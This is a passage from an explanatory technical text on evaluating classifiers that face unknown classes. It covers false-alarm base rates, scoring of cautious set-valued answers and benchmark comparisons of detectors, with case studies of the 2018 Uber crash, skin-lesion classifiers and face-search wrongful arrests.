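where a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the chance that a random correct answer gets more confidence than a random error. A classifier with a = 0.90 and r = 0.90 scores 0.014, and one with a = 0.95 and r = 0.80 scores 0.011. Lower is better, so the second wins by making fewer errors, although it is worse at spotting them. The most confident error now counts about twice as much as one in the middle. On five of six collections, the change altered which three of 13 methods came out on top.

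### Rare unknown classes and false alarms

None of these measures takes into account how rare unknown inputs are. Suppose one case in 1,000 comes from an unknown class, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown class | 100 | 90 |
| Known classes | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged cases, about 8%, come from an unknown class. If the builder sets the threshold to flag 5% of known cases, as in FPR@95, and the detector still catches 90% of unknown cases, that share falls below 2%.

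Benchmarks give a very different impression because they contain so many unknown inputs. The ImageNet test by Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 known images, and one of its difficult unknown collections alone has 49,000. In that mixture, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Whether it is good enough for 8% of flagged cases to be truly unknown depends on what is done with them. A reviewer who checks the 1,089 flagged cases instead of all 100,000 saves a lot of work and still finds 90 of the 100 unknown ones. But a system that automatically refuses service to everyone it flags would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop looking carefully.

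To make half of the flags correct, the detector would have to flag only 0.09% of known cases while still catching 90% of unknown ones. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data, because 10,000 known test cases would produce only about nine false flags. A builder should therefore estimate how common unknown cases are in use, and report the expected number of correct and false flags per day or per 1,000 cases.

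### Scoring cautious answers

Ordinary accuracy can't score an answer that names several classes, such as {A, B}. The simplest solution is *discounted accuracy*, which gives a set of n classes a score of 1/n if it contains the right one, and 0 otherwise. With two classes, a program that always answers {A, B} scores 0.5, the same as the average for a program that tosses a coin. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, object that most people would prefer {A, B}, which expresses the uncertainty, because the coin toss will sometimes be completely wrong.

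They therefore convert discounted accuracy d into a utility that gives some extra credit for caution. They suggest two versions, which give a correct set of two classes 0.65 or 0.8:

u65 = 1.6d − 0.6d²

u80 = 2.2d − 1.2d²

| Classes in a correct set | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

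The extra credit can reward caution too much. On a two-class problem where a good classifier is right 75% of the time, a program that answers {A, B} to every input scores 0.8 under u80, higher than the classifier's 0.75. Under u65 the same program scores only 0.65.

With two classes, choosing the utility of {A, B} also sets the cost of a rejection. If {A, B} is worth 0.8, a rejection has a cost of 0.2, and Chow's rule sets the reject threshold at 0.8. In the running example a rejection has a cost of 0.1, so the matching utility is 0.9. The classifier with a reject threshold of 0.9 then scores 0.988, compared with 0.977 for one that always answers. Under u65 it would score only 0.971 and look worse than the one that always answers. It is better to work out the utility from the real costs than to pick u65 or u80 because other papers use them.

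Every set of known classes scores 0 on an input from an unknown class. The measure therefore gives a confident {B} at x = 12 the same score as an empty set, so it can't show whether a classifier recognises novelty. Inputs from unknown classes need a separate count, unless the sets can include a joker for unseen classes. Even with a joker, the test should contain a realistic share of unknown inputs. If half the test inputs were unknown, putting the joker in every set would raise the score far too often.

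Probability ranges need another kind of test because no one can observe the true probability of a single case. A builder can collect cases with similar ranges and check how often each class occurs. If 200 cases have a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for class B, then 40 to 80 should be Bs, allowing for chance variation. The builder also has to report the average width of the ranges with the result, because very wide ranges pass easily.

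### Class confidence against specialised scores

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers on reject options, novelty detection and uncertainty all claimed to catch a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. They put methods from all these fields through the same tests, using six collections of images that included wild animals, tissue samples and house numbers. Some test images had blur, noise or other corruption, some showed new varieties of a known class, and some came from entirely new classes. For house numbers and wild animals, they created the new classes by leaving a random 40% of the classes out of training.

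The study measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. None of the specialised methods beat class confidence across the whole range of tests. On ordinary photographs of wild animals, for example, class confidence scored 62 (multiplied by 1,000), while three methods designed to detect failures scored between 96 and 143. The table compares class confidence with Mahalanobis distance, both using a vision transformer.

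| Known classes | Test | Class confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 14 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties of known classes | 70 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | Held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| Wild animals | Held-out species | 267 | 360 |

Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to detect new classes, did better on some of them but worse on everything else. It did particularly badly on new varieties of known classes. This supports using both kinds of score, as the combined rules do.

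The study also tested whether measures of uncertainty capture the kinds of uncertainty they are supposed to represent. Disagreement between versions of a network should be highest on new classes, while average uncertainty within versions should be better at catching errors on known ones. But disagreement had no advantage on new classes. On held-out animal species, it scored 218 and average uncertainty 175, where lower is better. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to split a network's uncertainty in two and report the parts as "doubt" and "ignorance".

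Some published results for class confidence are too low because of rounding. When a network's class confidence is very close to 1, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so many answers tie. On CIFAR-10, switching a vision transformer to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers from 0.86 to 0.95. Storing the scores before softmax at full precision can avoid most of these ties, although at x = 12 in the running example even 64-bit arithmetic would give a confidence of exactly 1.

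Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main measure. Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later showed its flaws, so the exact ranking of methods is less certain than the general result. The test also favours neither approach in one respect, because for new classes Jaeger and colleagues left out known images that the classifier had got wrong. Those results therefore show only how well a score separates unknown inputs from known images the classifier got right.

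### Results that do not carry over

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no overall winner. The best methods on ImageNet were often mediocre on small images, and vice versa. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets of tissue samples, surgery videos and brain scans, and the ranking changed almost completely. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors. "Near" unknown classes are harder to detect.

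| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Medical, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class confidence | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.532 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.576 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.716 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.497 | 0.675 | 0.961 |

ASH, which discards most of a late layer's output before computing the class scores, was the best of these methods on ImageNet but barely better than guessing on medical images. Mahalanobis distance over all layers was no better than guessing on ImageNet but by far the best method on medical images.

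Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this top result is misleading. The early layers of a network respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner or the staining of a sample. On tissue samples, the detector was better at picking out known classes imaged on a different scanner (0.992) than near unknown classes (0.918). It did much worse on a different cell type from the same laboratory and scanner. The detector therefore mostly recognised differences in equipment, which helps to detect new diseases only if their images also come from different equipment.

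The detector also had the advantage of weighting the layers using examples of both known and unknown inputs from the same collections as the test images. Zhang and colleagues kept their tuning classes separate, which may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

Class confidence was sometimes higher for unfamiliar inputs than for known ones. One classifier trained to recognise surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled known instruments "grasper", but 94% when it gave unfamiliar robotic instruments the same label.

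Changes to an image that leave its class the same can also make unknown classes harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and redrawn ImageNet pictures as known, the AUROC of class confidence on near unknown classes fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Most other detectors also lost over ten percentage points.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that larger DINOv3 networks detected CIFAR-100 images better, both with Mahalanobis distance and with the paper's own score. But DINOv3 still accepted most of the look-alikes collected by Rozumnyi and colleagues, so a builder should test even a newer network on the look-alikes that matter.

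### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never labelled her a pedestrian. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that by then it was too late to brake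 safely.

The closed list of classes was only part of the problem. It included "pedestrian", but the designers had not allowed for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a road. The system also had a class for unrecognised objects, "other", but it assigned them no goal, so it did not predict that they would head anywhere in particular. Labelling an object as unknown is of little use if the next program treats it as harmless.

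Other design choices made this much worse. *Blind Spot*, an article summarising the investigation, reports that the system reset its tracking each time the label changed. It therefore didn't detect that the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane, although her successive positions showed this however she was labelled. ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision* describes how Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the operator to step in. Police found that the operator had been watching a television show. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

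Either a longer list of classes or a rule to brake for anything moving into the lane might have helped. The case also shows the value of listing likely unknowns before testing, since it is not unusual for people to cross away from a crosswalk. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB called for developers to submit a safety self-assessment before they test on public roads.

### Skin conditions missing from the list

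Skin-condition classifiers receive a much higher share of unknown inputs. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu et al., 2020) describes a Google system whose main list had 26 conditions, with a second output covering 419. The 26 conditions made up about 80% of cases in primary care, so about one patient in five had something else. At that rate, about 96% of the cases flagged by the detector from the base-rate example would really be unknown.

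The best evidence on how such classifiers fail comes from a 2019 competition in which teams trained algorithms on images of eight kinds of skin lesion, and the organisers added other kinds to the test. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* (Combalia et al., 2022) reports that the algorithms beat dermatologists on most of the known categories. On images from categories missing from the training set, however, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of these images as malignant, which could lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

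Those errors come fairly directly from the closed list, though the teams couldn't detect the unknown category even when they knew it would appear. The dermatologists' low score suggests that many of the images were hard for anyone. Other errors were unrelated to the list. The best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over categories, was 82% on images from an older benchmark and 59% on a collection meant to be closer to clinical practice. Hair, pen marks and differences between hospitals also affected the results. In a clinic, unlike in this competition, a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions.

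### Face searches for people who are not in the database

A face search compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. Each person in the database is in effect a known class. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, a search that always returns a fixed number of candidates will return only wrong ones.

A similarity threshold allows the search to return nobody, but it has to be very strict for a large database. Suppose two different people exceed the threshold once in a million comparisons, and comparisons are independent. For someone who isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% with 100,000 faces. With 10 million faces, the search returns ten false matches on average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology therefore runs separate tests with people who are not in the database. Its reports distinguish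 searches with a strict threshold from investigative searches, which return candidates for a person to check.

In August 2025, The New York Times described a case in which New York police ran a still from a security video through facial recognition software. The software returned several candidates, including Trevis Williams. The victim picked Williams from a set of photographs, and police arrested him in April 2025. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data suggested that he had been miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

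Press accounts did not establish whether the right man was in the database, so it is uncertain how much of this came from the closed list. Every candidate was bound to be wrong if he was missing from it, but if he was there, the mistake arose in the search or in the human review, perhaps because the image was poor.

The later steps were a separate failure and would have been dangerous either way. A search of a large database finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness who then picks one of them adds much less evidence than it seems. Checking the arrested man's height and whereabouts would have provided independent evidence. When Detroit settled a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face search alone, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
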